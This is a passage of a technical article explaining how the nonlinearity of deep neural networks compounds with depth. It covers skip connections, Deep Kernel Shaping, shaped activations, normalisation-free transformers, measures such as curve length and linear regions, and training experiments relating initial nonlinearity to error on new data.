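Labatie's experiment with 500 blocks of two layers each closely followed this power law. The pre-activations stayed close to Gaussian, and the signal still varied in many directions. With a factor of 1.211 per layer and the same starting variance as before, the coefficient would be about 24 after 500 such blocks, compared with about $10^{83}$ after 1,000 layers without skip connections.

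### Adding a line to the activation function

A designer can also mix in a linear part within the activation function. Philipp called his version of this nonlinearity normalisation. In its basic form, it has four steps:

1. Choose a number $l$ and replace $\phi(s)$ with $\phi(s)+l\,s$.
2. Shift and scale the new function so that standard Gaussian inputs give outputs with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Do this for each layer in turn, starting at the input, so that every layer receives inputs of the expected size.
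4. Train the network with several values of $l$ and keep the best one. Philipp suggested initial coefficients between 1 and 5 as a starting range.

For ReLU, the squared factor after the first two steps is

$$\frac{(\tfrac12+l)^2+0.25}{(\tfrac12+l)^2+0.091}.$$

With $l=0$, the squared factor is 1.467 again. With $l=1$, the function has slope 1 for negative inputs and slope 2 for positive ones. Its mean output is 0.399 and its standard deviation is 1.53, so the second step subtracts 0.399 and divides by 1.53. The squared factor falls to 1.068 because the corner is now small compared with the straight part. After 48 layers, the coefficient is 4.8 instead of nearly 10,000.

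The added line acts like a skip connection around the activation function alone, whereas the usual skip connection also bypasses the weights. The line's output is also correlated with ReLU's, unlike the outputs of the two branches in the usual case, because ReLU already contains the line $s/2$.

Philipp reported very large reductions in error on new data when he applied the method to networks with an unsuitable coefficient or strong neuron bias. He also invented arbitrary activation functions. Networks with these functions had erratic error rates until he normalised them, after which their errors came close to the best he had achieved. He concluded that an activation function's degree of nonlinearity matters more than its overall shape.

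Normalisation layers and skip connections are still useful. Normalisation layers also keep the signal under control as the weights change during training, and skip connections lowered the error in Philipp's experiments by more than their effect on nonlinearity could explain.

### Deep Kernel Shaping

In *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), Martens, Ballard and colleagues started from the correlation map of the whole network. In a deep network, this map often sends nearly all correlations to almost the same value, and they argued that such networks train slowly or do badly on new data. They also wanted to avoid the opposite extreme, a network so close to linear that its weights have to change a lot before it does anything nonlinear.

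Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, imposes four conditions:

- An input with an average square of 1 keeps that average square.
- Small differences in length between inputs neither grow nor shrink. This prevents the instability that occurs with the square function.
- Uncorrelated inputs stay uncorrelated, so the correlation map has $C(0)=0$.
- The slope of the correlation map at 1 equals a chosen target slightly above 1.

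When $C(0)=0$, this slope is the square of the nonlinearity coefficient. The last condition therefore sets the nonlinearity of the whole network in advance.

The designer first works out how the slope for the network depends on the slope for a single layer. In a stack of $N$ layers, it is the single-layer slope raised to the power $N$. With skip connections, each layer's slope is first averaged with the slope of 1 for the linear path. The next step is to solve for the single-layer slope that gives the target. For a target of 1.5 and 48 layers, this is $1.5^{1/48}$, or about 1.0085. Finally, the designer replaces each activation function with

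$$\gamma\,\big(\phi(\alpha s+\beta)+\delta\big)$$

and solves for the four constants that satisfy the conditions.

A target of 1.5 corresponds to a coefficient of 1.22 for the whole network, about the same as for a single ReLU layer with batch normalisation. For tanh, scaling the inputs down to 32% of their usual size would give the required slope of 1.0085, though a shift is also needed to meet the condition on lengths. The network can still represent the same functions because its weights and added constants can undo the shifts and scalings. Philipp's method adds a new linear term instead.

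Martens and colleagues trained residual networks without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These networks trained about as fast as standard ResNets, with slightly worse results on new data. Networks without skip connections achieved similar results with a stronger training procedure, such as Shampoo or K-FAC, which adjusts its steps to the estimated curvature of the loss. K-FAC alone did not train these networks as fast. The method worked with many activation functions, including the sigmoid, which suggests that the sigmoid's poor record in deep networks is due in large part to how designers scale and centre it.

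### A straight segment around zero

In *Activation function design for deep networks*, Murray, Abrol and Tanner (2021) proposed bounded activation functions that are exactly linear between $-a$ and $a$. They studied plain networks with random added constants, where correlations between inputs usually rise towards 1 too quickly. Making the constants very small was an earlier remedy, but it also makes the signal shrink towards zero with depth. Murray and colleagues proved that a wide linear segment also prevents the correlations from rising too quickly. Their bounds on the rate of convergence depend on the variance of the constants divided by $a^2$, so widening the segment has the same effect as shrinking the constants.

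The simplest such function returns $s$ between $-a$ and $a$ and stays at $-a$ or $a$ beyond those points. With batch normalisation, its inputs have standard deviation 1, and the formula for the per-layer factor gives:

| Half-width of the segment, $a$ | Share of inputs outside it | Factor | Coefficient after 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 1.150 | 825 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.018 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.001 | 1.06 |

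Widening the segment from one standard deviation to two makes the function about as linear as the sigmoid. At three standard deviations, even 48 layers together are almost linear.

In training experiments by Murray and colleagues, these functions shortened training and improved accuracy on both the training data and new data. The shape of the function outside the linear segment had relatively little effect. The researchers could also train networks with much larger added constants than had previously worked. Networks with small but not tiny constants trained best, which is another reason to widen the segment instead.

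### Shaped activation functions

All these methods use a finite network with a chosen depth. Theorists have a related problem when they let the depth $L$ and the width $n$ go to infinity together. With a fixed activation function, the nonlinearity either grows without limit or the representations of all inputs become indistinguishable. Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, used activation functions that approach a straight line as the network grows. For a smooth function with $\phi(0)=0$ and slope 1 at zero, the shaped version is

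$$\phi_s(x)=s\,\phi(x/s)=x+\frac{\phi''(0)}{2s}x^2+\frac{\phi'''(0)}{6s^2}x^3+\cdots$$

A larger $s$ stretches the curve so that the inputs stay closer to its straight centre. Stretching can't straighten ReLU, because its corner is equally sharp at every scale, so the shaped version is $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)/s$.

$s$ should grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Random differences between neurons change the covariances of the representations, and the variance of these changes adds up to about $L/n$ over $L$ layers. The nonlinear part of a shaped function changes the covariances by about $1/s^2$ per layer, always in the same direction, for a total of about $L/s^2$. When $s^2$ is proportional to $n$, both effects stay finite as $L$ and $n$ grow in a fixed ratio. A much larger $s$ gives the same result as a linear network, while with a much smaller $s$ the nonlinear effect dominates and the limit no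 longer depends on the ratio of depth to width.

For shaped ReLU, the squared per-layer factor is about $1+1/(2\pi s^2)$. In a network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons and $s=\sqrt{1000}$, the slope is 1 on the left and 1.03 on the right, and the infinite-width product rule gives a coefficient of only 1.08. Smooth functions with curvature at zero behave the same way, because their nonlinear share of the variance is also of order $1/s^2$. Tanh has no curvature at zero, so its share is of order $1/s^4$. A tanh network shaped this way therefore becomes linear in the limit for inputs of the standard length. It still responds nonlinearly to changes in input length, because longer inputs reach further onto the flatter parts of the curve.

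Hanin and Jiang used this limit to study when depth helps explain data. In Bayesian inference, the random starting weights give every function a probability, which the data then update. The evidence for an architecture is the probability it gave the data before this update. The important quantity is the effective depth $LP/n$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. When it is small, the effect of depth on the evidence is the sum of a term for a linear network, which is never negative, and a term for the nonlinearity, which can be negative.

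For shaped ReLU with nearly uncorrelated inputs of standard length and labels without noise, depth increases the evidence if

$$\frac14\,(Y-1)^2+\frac{\kappa}{4\pi}\,(T-Y)>0,$$

where $Y$ is the average squared label, $T$ is the square of the sum of all labels divided by $P$, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the nonlinearity. Suppose half the labels are 2 and half are −2. Then $Y=4$ and $T=0$, so depth helps only if $\kappa$ is below about 7. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the first term is zero, and any nonlinearity makes depth harmful. Labels that mostly share a sign make $T$ large and favour depth. This fits the behaviour of ReLU, whose positive mean output makes unrelated inputs look alike.

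The result covers only the first-order effect of small effective depths. It applies to Bayesian inference, not gradient-based training, and requires fewer training examples than input dimensions.

### Transformers without normalisation layers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are also residual networks. They process a sequence, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. Each block has an attention part, which mixes information from different positions in the sequence, and a small fully connected network, which processes each position separately. A skip connection bypasses each part. The usual design applies layer normalisation at the start of each part, but some recent designs replace it with $\tanh(\alpha h)$ or the similar S-curve $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha h)$, where $\alpha$ is trainable.

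*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) calculates how the average squared size of the Jacobian grows with the number of blocks $b$ in both designs. This quantity measures the growth of gradients, and it differs from the nonlinearity coefficient because it isn't divided by the spread of the outputs.

In both designs, each block adds about the same variance to the signal, so the variance after $b$ blocks is proportional to $b$. Layer normalisation divides by the size of the signal, so block $b$ multiplies the squared Jacobian by about $1+\zeta/b$, and the product over all blocks grows as $b^\zeta$. An S-curve doesn't rescale its inputs, so they grow with depth and most end up on its flat ends. The share near the steep centre falls only as $1/\sqrt b$, so the multiplier for block $b$ is 1 plus a constant over $\sqrt b$. The product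 then grows roughly as $e^{\sqrt{b/\lambda}}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the weights and on $\alpha$, which is slower than exponential growth but faster than any power of $b$.

Attention slows the growth in both cases. Alekseev assumed that an untrained attention layer simply averages over all positions. A small change at one position then has almost no effect on the average, so attention adds very little to the squared Jacobian. But it does add to the signal, which dilutes the contribution of the fully connected parts. With layer normalisation, the exponent is

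$$\zeta=\frac{M}{M+A},$$

where $M$ and $A$ are the variances that the fully connected part and the attention part add per block. Without attention, the exponent would be 1. With the usual starting weights of a vision transformer, $M$ is twice $A$, so the exponent is 2/3. Over 128 blocks, the squared Jacobian then grows about 25-fold instead of 128-fold. Quadrupling the number of blocks multiplies this growth by only 2.5, whereas with an S-curve it squares the main growth factor.

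The theory also assumes that the representations at all positions have the same length and that every pair has the same correlation. Real images don't meet these assumptions, but Alekseev's predictions for a 128-block vision transformer on CIFAR-100 images were typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured values in the middle and later blocks. The simple theory was less accurate for large attention weights, and Alekseev had to add a term that tracks how changes at different positions become correlated.

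Short training runs on the same images agreed with the theory. Transformers with the erf curve learned more slowly as Alekseev added blocks, and beyond a certain depth they failed to learn. Those with layer normalisation learned at about the same speed at every depth tested and tolerated starting weights up to four times as large. A smaller $\alpha$ kept the erf transformers stable at greater depths, but an initial value of 0.1 made learning much slower. Smaller training steps also helped when $\alpha$ was large. Alekseev ran each configuration only once, mostly for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results show where training becomes unstable but not which design is most accurate in the end.

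## Measures of complexity that tell a different story

Two years before Philipp and Carbonell published their claim, other researchers reported exponential growth with depth in different quantities. They sent a path of inputs, such as a circle, through a random network and studied the curve that the outputs traced. The curve's length and total bending both seemed to grow exponentially. A third measure, for ReLU networks, is the number of straight pieces in the curve. Later work showed that in plain ReLU networks with the usual starting weights, the expected length doesn't grow with depth, and the number of pieces depends on the total number of neurons, not the number of layers.

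### Length and curvature

If the input moves along a path $x(t)$, the output moves at speed $\lVert J(x(t))\,x'(t)\rVert$, where $J$ is the network's Jacobian. The length of the output curve is the integral of this speed over $t$. A long curve isn't necessarily complicated, since a linear network that doubles its inputs also doubles the curve's length.

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) proved lower bounds on the expected length in plain networks of width $n$ with random weights of variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. For ReLU, the published bound grows by a factor of about $\sigma_w$ per layer in wide networks. For hard tanh, which returns its input unchanged between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 beyond those points, the constants in the proof guarantee growth in wide layers only if the weight variance is above about $25/n$. This is far more than necessary,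 since a wide hard tanh network without biases is chaotic at any variance above $1/n$.

The curvature of a curve at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. Total curvature measures how far the curve's direction turns along its whole length. Doubling the size of a circle doubles its length and halves its curvature, so its total curvature stays at one full turn. Like the nonlinearity coefficient, total curvature therefore does not depend on the scale of the outputs.

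Poole and colleagues worked out how it changes with depth in wide networks. Let $E$ be the squared speed along the curve, averaged over neurons, and $G$ the squared rate at which the curve's direction turns. Once the average squared pre-activation has settled at $q^*$, their formulas amount to

$$E_{l+1}=\chi\,E_l,\qquad G_{l+1}=G_l+\frac{3\chi_2}{\chi}\,E_l,$$

where $\chi$ is the slope of the correlation map at 1 and $\chi_2=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi''(\sqrt{q^*}s)^2]$ measures how sharply the activation function bends. Each layer keeps the existing turns and adds new ones in proportion to $E$. In the chaotic phase, $E$ grows exponentially, and so do the new turns. In the ordered phase, $E$ shrinks so fast that the total levels off.

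For a tanh network with weights of variance $2.54/n$, which keep $q^*$ at 1, $\chi$ is 1.178 and $\chi_2$ is 0.76. After 48 activation functions, a circle is about 50 times as long, and its tangent makes about 170 full turns instead of one. This network's coefficient is also 50. Poole and colleagues' result therefore agrees with exponential compounding, under the same condition, $\chi > 1$. Their formula doesn't cover ReLU, because all of ReLU's bending happens at its corner, where the second derivative is infinite.

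This growth requires depth. Poole and colleagues proved that with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, the length of a circle's image, measured on the same per-neuron scale, grows no faster than the square root of the width, whatever the weights.

### Length in standard ReLU networks

For ReLU, the story is different. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, studied plain networks with the usual weight variance of $2/n$. They proved that the ratio of output length to input length has an average of approximately

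$$\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{out}}}{n_{\text{in}}}}\;\exp\Big(-\frac58\sum_l\frac1{n_l}\Big),$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs and the sum runs over the hidden layers. A further constant, close to 1, depends only on the number of outputs.

The main step is to follow a small displacement through the layers. With weights of variance $2/n$, its average squared length stays the same at every layer, apart from a factor equal to the ratio of outputs to inputs. In the worst case, each layer could stretch the direction that the previous layer stretched most, but independent random weights make this alignment very unlikely.

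The exponential term describes shrinkage at finite width. Random fluctuations leave the average squared length unchanged but spread the lengths out, which lowers the average length. For 48 hidden layers, the shrinkage is about 3% with 1,000 neurons per layer and 26% with 100. Hanin and colleagues also bounded the variance by $n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}$, so extremely long curves can't be common. In their simulations, the average length closely followed the formula and fell with depth. *Expected Gradients of Maxout Networks and Consequences to Parameter Initialization* (2023) gives a similar upper bound for wide maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several weighted sums.

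This contradicts the bound published in 2016, which implies that with $\sigma_w=\sqrt2$ the length grows by a factor of about 1.41 per layer. Hanin and colleagues traced the conflict to a missing factor of 2 in the statement of the theorem, and Raghu's group confirmed the error. The proof gives a factor of $\sigma_w/2$, or about 0.71. Over 48 layers, the published factor compounds to about 17 million and the correct one to about 0.00000006. The corrected bound holds, but it guarantees growth only when the weight variance is above $4/n$. Raghu and colleagues had noticed that an image classifier with $\sigma_w^2=2$ showed no exponential growth before training.

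With larger weights, the length of output curves grows exponentially with depth. In a plain 49-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling the weight variance makes every output curve about 24 million times as long. But this only rescales the outputs, so the nonlinearity coefficient stays at 8.8.

### Straight pieces

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions. If the input moves along a line, the output follows a chain of straight pieces, with a breakpoint wherever a neuron's pre-activation changes sign. The number of pieces need not multiply with each layer, because a layer doesn't necessarily cut every existing piece into several new ones.

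With suitable weights, the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Guido Montúfar and colleagues constructed networks in which each layer folds the input space, so whatever the later layers do in one part of the space repeats in all the others. As *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates their result, a network with $L$ layers of width $n$ and $n_0$ inputs can have at least $\lfloor n/n_0\rfloor^{\,n_0(L-1)}$ regions. With two inputs and ten layers of width 20, that is $10^{18}$ regions.

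Matus Telgarsky's sawtooth, from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), is a simpler example with one input. Take the triangle

$$T(s)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. If we apply $T$ again, the output runs through the whole triangle once on the way up and once on the way down. Each application doubles the number of pieces, so $L$ applications give $2^L$.

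Montúfar and colleagues left open how many weight settings give a particular number of regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) answers a version of this question for random weights and biases, showing that the average number of pieces along a line segment is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the total number of neurons, however the neurons are arranged in layers. A neuron creates a breakpoint only where its pre-activation crosses zero. If the pre-activation changes at a moderate rate, it can't cross zero many times within a short distance, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of pieces instead of multiplying those already there.

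Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025), in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, studied networks with one input, weights of variance $2/n$ and random biases. They found that in the infinite-width limit, each neuron creates one breakpoint on average over the whole input line, whichever layer it is in. A network with 48 layers of 1,000 neurons therefore has about 48,000 linear pieces.

Depth can even reduce the number of linear pieces within a fixed interval. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (Özkan and Hirsch, 2026) derives the expected number of breakpoints in any interval, starting from networks of finite width. With weights of variance $1/n$ and added constants of variance 1, a single layer of 192 neurons gives 97 pieces on average between −1 and 1. For the same number of neurons in three layers of 64, the formula gives 69.1, and simulations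 gave 68.7. The breakpoints of deeper neurons tend to lie further from zero, so fewer of them fall in the interval.

For networks with several inputs, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves a similar bound that doesn't depend on depth. For two inputs, the estimated number of regions in the whole plane is half the square of the number of neurons. The network that can have $10^{18}$ regions has 180 hidden neurons, so with random weights it would typically have about 16,000 regions.

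### Why the measures disagree

All these measures start from the network's sensitivity to small displacements, but they compare it with different things. Length uses the sensitivity directly, which stays constant with depth in a plain ReLU network with weights of variance $2/n$.

The number of pieces depends on how fast a pre-activation changes compared with its overall size. Özkan and Hirsch's calculation uses a classical result, the Kac–Rice formula. If the typical size of a Gaussian pre-activation stays constant along a path, it crosses zero at an average rate of

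$$\frac1\pi\times\frac{\text{typical slope}}{\text{typical size}}.$$

In a plain ReLU network without biases, the slope and size of the pre-activations stay constant with depth. If the input goes once around a circle centred on the origin, each neuron's pre-activation therefore crosses zero twice on average, whatever its layer.

The nonlinearity coefficient compares sensitivity with the spread of the outputs around their mean. In a plain ReLU network, this spread shrinks while the overall size of the outputs stays constant. After 48 activation functions, the distance between the outputs for two unrelated inputs has shrunk to about 11% of its original value. The output curve keeps its original length but fits into a space about a ninth as wide, which gives the coefficient of 8.8.

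Batch normalisation removes this difference by keeping both the overall size and the spread of each pre-activation at 1, so each layer multiplies the sensitivity by 1.21. For a path through typical inputs, with the batch's means and standard deviations held fixed, the Kac–Rice formula implies that the number of zero crossings per neuron grows by the same factor. A neuron in layer 48 would cross zero about 8,000 times as often as one in the first layer.

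This last result is an inference, not a published theorem. It doesn't contradict Hanin and Rolnick, because their second theorem requires the gradients of all neurons to stay below a fixed limit, and in networks with batch normalisation the gradients grow exponentially with depth.

| Measure | Question it answers | Plain ReLU, variance $2/n$ | ReLU with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve length | How far does the output travel along a path? | Almost constant | Grows by 1.21 per layer |
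| Total curvature | How much does the output curve change direction? | Formula does not apply | Formula does not apply |
| Straight pieces | How often does some neuron switch on or off? | Constant per neuron | Grows by 1.21 per layer for each neuron (inferred) |
| Nonlinearity coefficient | How soon do linear approximations fail, compared with the spread of the data? | Rises by about 0.15 per layer | Grows by 1.21 per layer |

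The crossing formula also helps to explain a result in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025), which studies the boundary of the region where a random network's output exceeds a threshold. For activation functions such as ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, a single number determines whether the expected size of this boundary vanishes, stays constant or grows exponentially with depth. If the output's overall variance is fixed, the expected size is proportional to the square root of the whole network's slope, $\chi^L$, so it grows exponentially when $\chi$ is above 1.

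A batch normalisation layer shortens a curve whenever the incoming signal has a standard deviation above 1, even if the layers around it lengthen the curve by more. Raghu and colleagues' observation that these layers shortened the output curve can therefore be consistent with the growth in the table. Their observation also came from a partly trained image classifier whose normalisation layers were already "poorly behaved" at the start because some variances were close to zero.

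### Many pieces with little nonlinearity

The number of pieces also doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each breakpoint. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outputs of Telgarsky's sawtooth are evenly spread too, and its slope is always $2^L$ or $-2^L$. Its nonlinearity coefficient is therefore $2^L$, which equals its number of pieces and the distance its output travels.

But a network can use the same triangles to build an almost straight function. Let $T_k$ be the triangle applied $k$ times. As Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, explain, the sum

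$$x-\frac{T_1(x)}{4}-\frac{T_2(x)}{16}-\frac{T_3(x)}{64}-\cdots$$

converges to $x^2$. After $L$ triangles the function has $2^L$ pieces, but it's practically a parabola. On evenly spread inputs, the parabola has an average squared slope of 4/3 and an output variance of 4/45, and the inputs have a variance of 1/12. Its coefficient is therefore $\sqrt{1.25}$, or 1.12, less than that of a single ReLU with standard Gaussian inputs.

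Exponentially many pieces help approximate a smooth curve very accurately, whereas a high coefficient means that the function varies rapidly across the data.

### Possible, typical and learned functions

The sawtooth needs precisely chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of such a network, and most of its pieces disappeared. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) considers a systematic change, in which each layer's triangle $T$ is scaled down to $aT$, with $a$ at most ½. Each layer's output then never exceeds ½, so the next layer uses only the rising half of its triangle and folds nothing. The result after $L$ layers is still a single triangle, with height $a(2a)^{L-1}$. The paper concludes that the sawtooth's advantage from depth disappears if we measure a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of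 the number of its neurons.

Constructions like the sawtooth show what an architecture can represent, whereas the averages describe what it computes with random weights. Hanin and Rolnick argued that the functions a network is likely to learn have region counts much closer to those of random functions than to those of the extreme constructions. They trained networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The counts dipped slightly early in training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially. Even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, where more regions would help, the counts usually stayed comparable to those at the start of training.

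Gradient-based training can't easily add pieces, because their number doesn't change smoothly with the weights. Milkert and colleagues therefore designed a network that has exponentially many pieces from the start. Each layer is four neurons wide and applies a triangle-shaped function whose peak can move left or right. The first stage of training adjusts only the positions of the peaks, so a network with $d$ layers keeps $2^d$ pieces throughout this stage. On simple convex functions of one variable, these networks reached errors several orders of magnitude lower than networks of the same size with random starting weights. Exponentially many pieces are therefore useful for some tasks, but standard random weights and ordinary training rarely produce them.

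The total number of breakpoints can stay stable while their locations change. Özkan and Hirsch trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, and counted how often neurons switched on or off along straight lines between pairs of new cases. Before training, their formula predicted the counts well. After training, the counts fell by 24% between two malignant cases and by 23% between two benign ones, but rose by 19% between a malignant and a benign case. Between random points unrelated to the data, they changed by only 4%. This pattern held across ten splits of the data, though all ten came from one small dataset.

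## Whether initial nonlinearity matters after training

The nonlinearity coefficient of an untrained network is useful to a designer only if it predicts how the trained network will perform. Most of the evidence that it does comes from two large experiments on small datasets, which Philipp and Carbonell published in 2018 and Philipp extended in 2021. In studies of language models published in 2025 and 2026, the relationship is more complicated.

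### The training experiments

In 2018 Philipp and Carbonell trained 750 randomly generated fully connected networks, 250 on each of three datasets. Two were the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The third, waveform-noise, is much smaller, with 5,000 examples, each a list of 40 numbers describing one of three types of wave. The networks had between 3 and 49 layers, and each used one of eight activation functions. Some had batch normalisation, some had layer normalisation and some had neither. About half had skip connections. Each network had roughly a million trainable weights, so the deeper ones were narrower.

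Whether a network succeeds can depend on its learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, and the best rate differs greatly between designs. Philipp and Carbonell therefore trained every network with 40 starting rates, each three times the previous one, for 30,000 runs in all, and kept each network's run with the lowest error on held-out data. They also trained the 250 waveform-noise networks with Adam at 40 rates, and with ordinary gradient descent at 60 rates to see how low the training error could go, bringing the total to 55,000 runs.

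On all three datasets, networks with an initial coefficient between about 1 and 3 reached the lowest errors on new data. The further a network started from this range, the higher its lowest achievable error. Training with Adam gave nearly the same results.

Philipp later added 552 convolutional networks with 20 layers each, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 learning rates, and widened the recommended range for the initial coefficient to between 1 and 5. All but one of the networks that started above about 100,000 did no better than random guessing on new data. The correlation between the logarithm of the initial coefficient and the error on new data was between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the dataset and type of network.

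We can convert these limits to depths using the per-layer factors. With batch normalisation and no skip connections, the predicted coefficient passes 5 at the ninth ReLU layer, the 20th tanh layer and the 47th SELU layer. It passes 100,000 at the 61st ReLU layer. The 49-layer ReLU networks have a measured coefficient of 7,376, which is between the two limits. Networks in this range may beat random guessing but should do much worse than a well-designed network.

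Too little nonlinearity is also a problem. The 2018 measurements were too noisy to show this, but many of the later convolutional networks were almost linear, and these had high errors even on their training images. A linear classifier gets about 60% of CIFAR-10 images wrong, whether or not it was trained on them.

### Why oversensitive networks fail on new data

A classifier can classify new inputs correctly only if it usually gives them the same label as similar training inputs. In a highly nonlinear network, however, a tiny random change to the input is enough to corrupt the output. A new photograph of a cat differs from every training photograph by far more than that, so fitting the training photographs barely helps the network classify the new one.

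Philipp tested this explanation by repeating his noise experiment, but instead of adding noise he moved each training input part of the way towards the nearest test input before measuring the error. The boundary between the networks that tolerated the change and those that failed was again near the predicted coefficient, which is 10 when each input moves a tenth of the way.

The networks tolerated these changes slightly better than random noise of the same nominal strength, partly because the nearest test input was, on average, only 65% as far away as a random Gaussian input.

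The same problem already appears in the first training step. Philipp considered a very small step computed on the whole training set, and divided the resulting reduction in loss on new data by the reduction in loss on the training data. For untrained networks, this ratio was about 1 when the coefficient was near 1, and it fell to almost 0 at a coefficient of about 30. Above that, the first step improves the fit to the training data but barely reduces the loss on new data. Later steps must help more with new data, because some networks that started well above 30 still beat random guessing.

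### Fitting the training data

High errors on new data could mean that training had failed. Schoenholz and colleagues (*Deep Information Propagation*, 2017) and Xiao and colleagues (in a 2018 study of very deep convolutional networks) reported that networks highly sensitive to small input changes are untrainable. Yang and colleagues found the same for very deep networks with batch normalisation and the usual starting weights.

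Philipp and Carbonell disagreed. Several of their waveform-noise networks with very high coefficients reached zero or near-zero training error. They attributed this to their wide search over learning rates and to 64-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 16 digits.

The successful learning rates could be extremely small, in one case $4\times10^{-19}$. For these networks, the best rate was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the coefficient. This was partly because the gradients were roughly proportional to the coefficient, so the rate had to shrink by the same factor just to keep the weight changes the same size. The weight changes also had to be smaller because the output was so sensitive to them.

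Such small changes are easily lost in rounding errors. When Philipp repeated the experiment in 32-bit arithmetic, training failed for networks whose coefficient stayed above about $10^7$. The noise calculation predicts this. Because 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits, rounding acts like noise of about one part in $10^7$, just enough to corrupt the output at that coefficient.

Batch normalisation adds another kind of noise from the random choice of batches. Many highly nonlinear networks with batch normalisation failed to train on batches of 250 examples but succeeded when every batch contained all 3,000 training examples.

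The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as trainable. A network that needs 64-bit arithmetic and a learning rate of $10^{-18}$ is untrainable for most practical purposes. None of Philipp's highly nonlinear convolutional networks trained successfully. They all ran in 32-bit arithmetic and used batch normalisation or random alterations of the training images. Still, the successful fully connected networks show that a network can fit its training data almost perfectly and remain too nonlinear to be useful on other data.

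### How the coefficient changes during training

Training lowers the coefficient of most networks. Among networks that started below about 100,000, higher initial coefficients fell by larger factors but still tended to end higher. Networks that beat random guessing on new data finished with coefficients between roughly 1 and 100. The best networks finished in a narrower range that depended on the dataset.

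The fully connected networks that memorised their training data despite a huge initial coefficient had almost exactly the same coefficient after training. Their weights hardly changed, and the relative size of the total change was inversely proportional to the coefficient.

These networks also made little use of their depth. Philipp replaced the effect of the weight changes in some layers with a linear approximation. For most networks with final coefficients above about 10,000, the output stayed within 1% of its true value even when every path from input to output passed through at most two layers with trained weights. Training such a deep network is therefore much like training a very shallow one.

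The only exception to the limit of 100,000 was a waveform-noise network with an initial coefficient of about $10^{10}$. At its best learning rate, the first step changed the weights by several orders of magnitude more than their original size. The coefficient ended at about 10, and the network did fairly well on new data. A high initial coefficient therefore doesn't always cause high errors, but it usually does, because ordinary training doesn't remove it.

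The product rule doesn't hold after training either. Philipp measured the coefficient of each layer separately and multiplied the results. Before training, the product was close to the coefficient of the whole network, except in networks with the instability of the square function and in a few outliers. After training, the two were only weakly related, and for many waveform-noise networks the product was far below 1. This is unsurprising because the rule depends on independent random weights.

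### Datasets that need more nonlinearity

The recommended range also depends on the data. Philipp estimated how nonlinear a dataset is by taking pairs of examples and dividing the difference between their labels by the distance between their inputs, both relative to the spread of the data. For pairs with different labels, the ratio was close to 1 in all three datasets. This is a crude estimate, because random high-dimensional data would give the same result. The ratio would be much higher for a dataset in which inputs with different labels were tightly clustered together.

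Philipp built such datasets from waveform-noise. He picked two random points and moved each input most of the way towards one of them, chosen at random, without changing its label. This creates two distant clusters, each containing all three types of wave. If the inputs move 99% of the way, the typical spread within a cluster is about a seventieth of the overall spread, so the classifier has to distinguish between inputs that are very close together.

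On each of six datasets made this way, Philipp trained 19 two-layer sawtooth networks that differed only in how rapidly the sawtooth oscillated. The best initial coefficient rose to about 10,000 as the clusters became tighter. Nearly linear networks could still adapt when the inputs had moved 90% of the way, but they failed badly at 99% and above.

This experiment comes closest of all these to isolating the effect of nonlinearity, because its networks had the same depth and layout. It supports the idea that a network's nonlinearity should match the task's. On this view, the range of 1 to 5 is a rule for data without tight clusters of mixed labels. Philipp believed that most practical datasets are of this kind.

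### The value of depth

On CIFAR-10, Philipp and Carbonell's deeper networks tended to have higher errors on new data. They suspected this was mainly because these networks had higher coefficients, and conjectured that great depth has no significant practical benefit in fully connected networks. Philipp later reported no benefit beyond about ten layers.

However, the deeper networks may have done worse partly because they were narrower. The experiment fixed the number of weights, so a three-layer network for CIFAR-10 had about 670 neurons per layer, while a 49-layer network had about 140.

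The conjecture also doesn't extend to transformers. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses how a transformer can infer a rule from examples in its input. If the rule is nonlinear, a transformer with only linear attention layers can't do better than a linear least-squares fit, however deep it is. Adding feed-forward layers, the small fully connected networks in each block, removes this limit. Depth then helps, because several blocks can represent much richer nonlinear features than one.

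### Is nonlinearity the cause?

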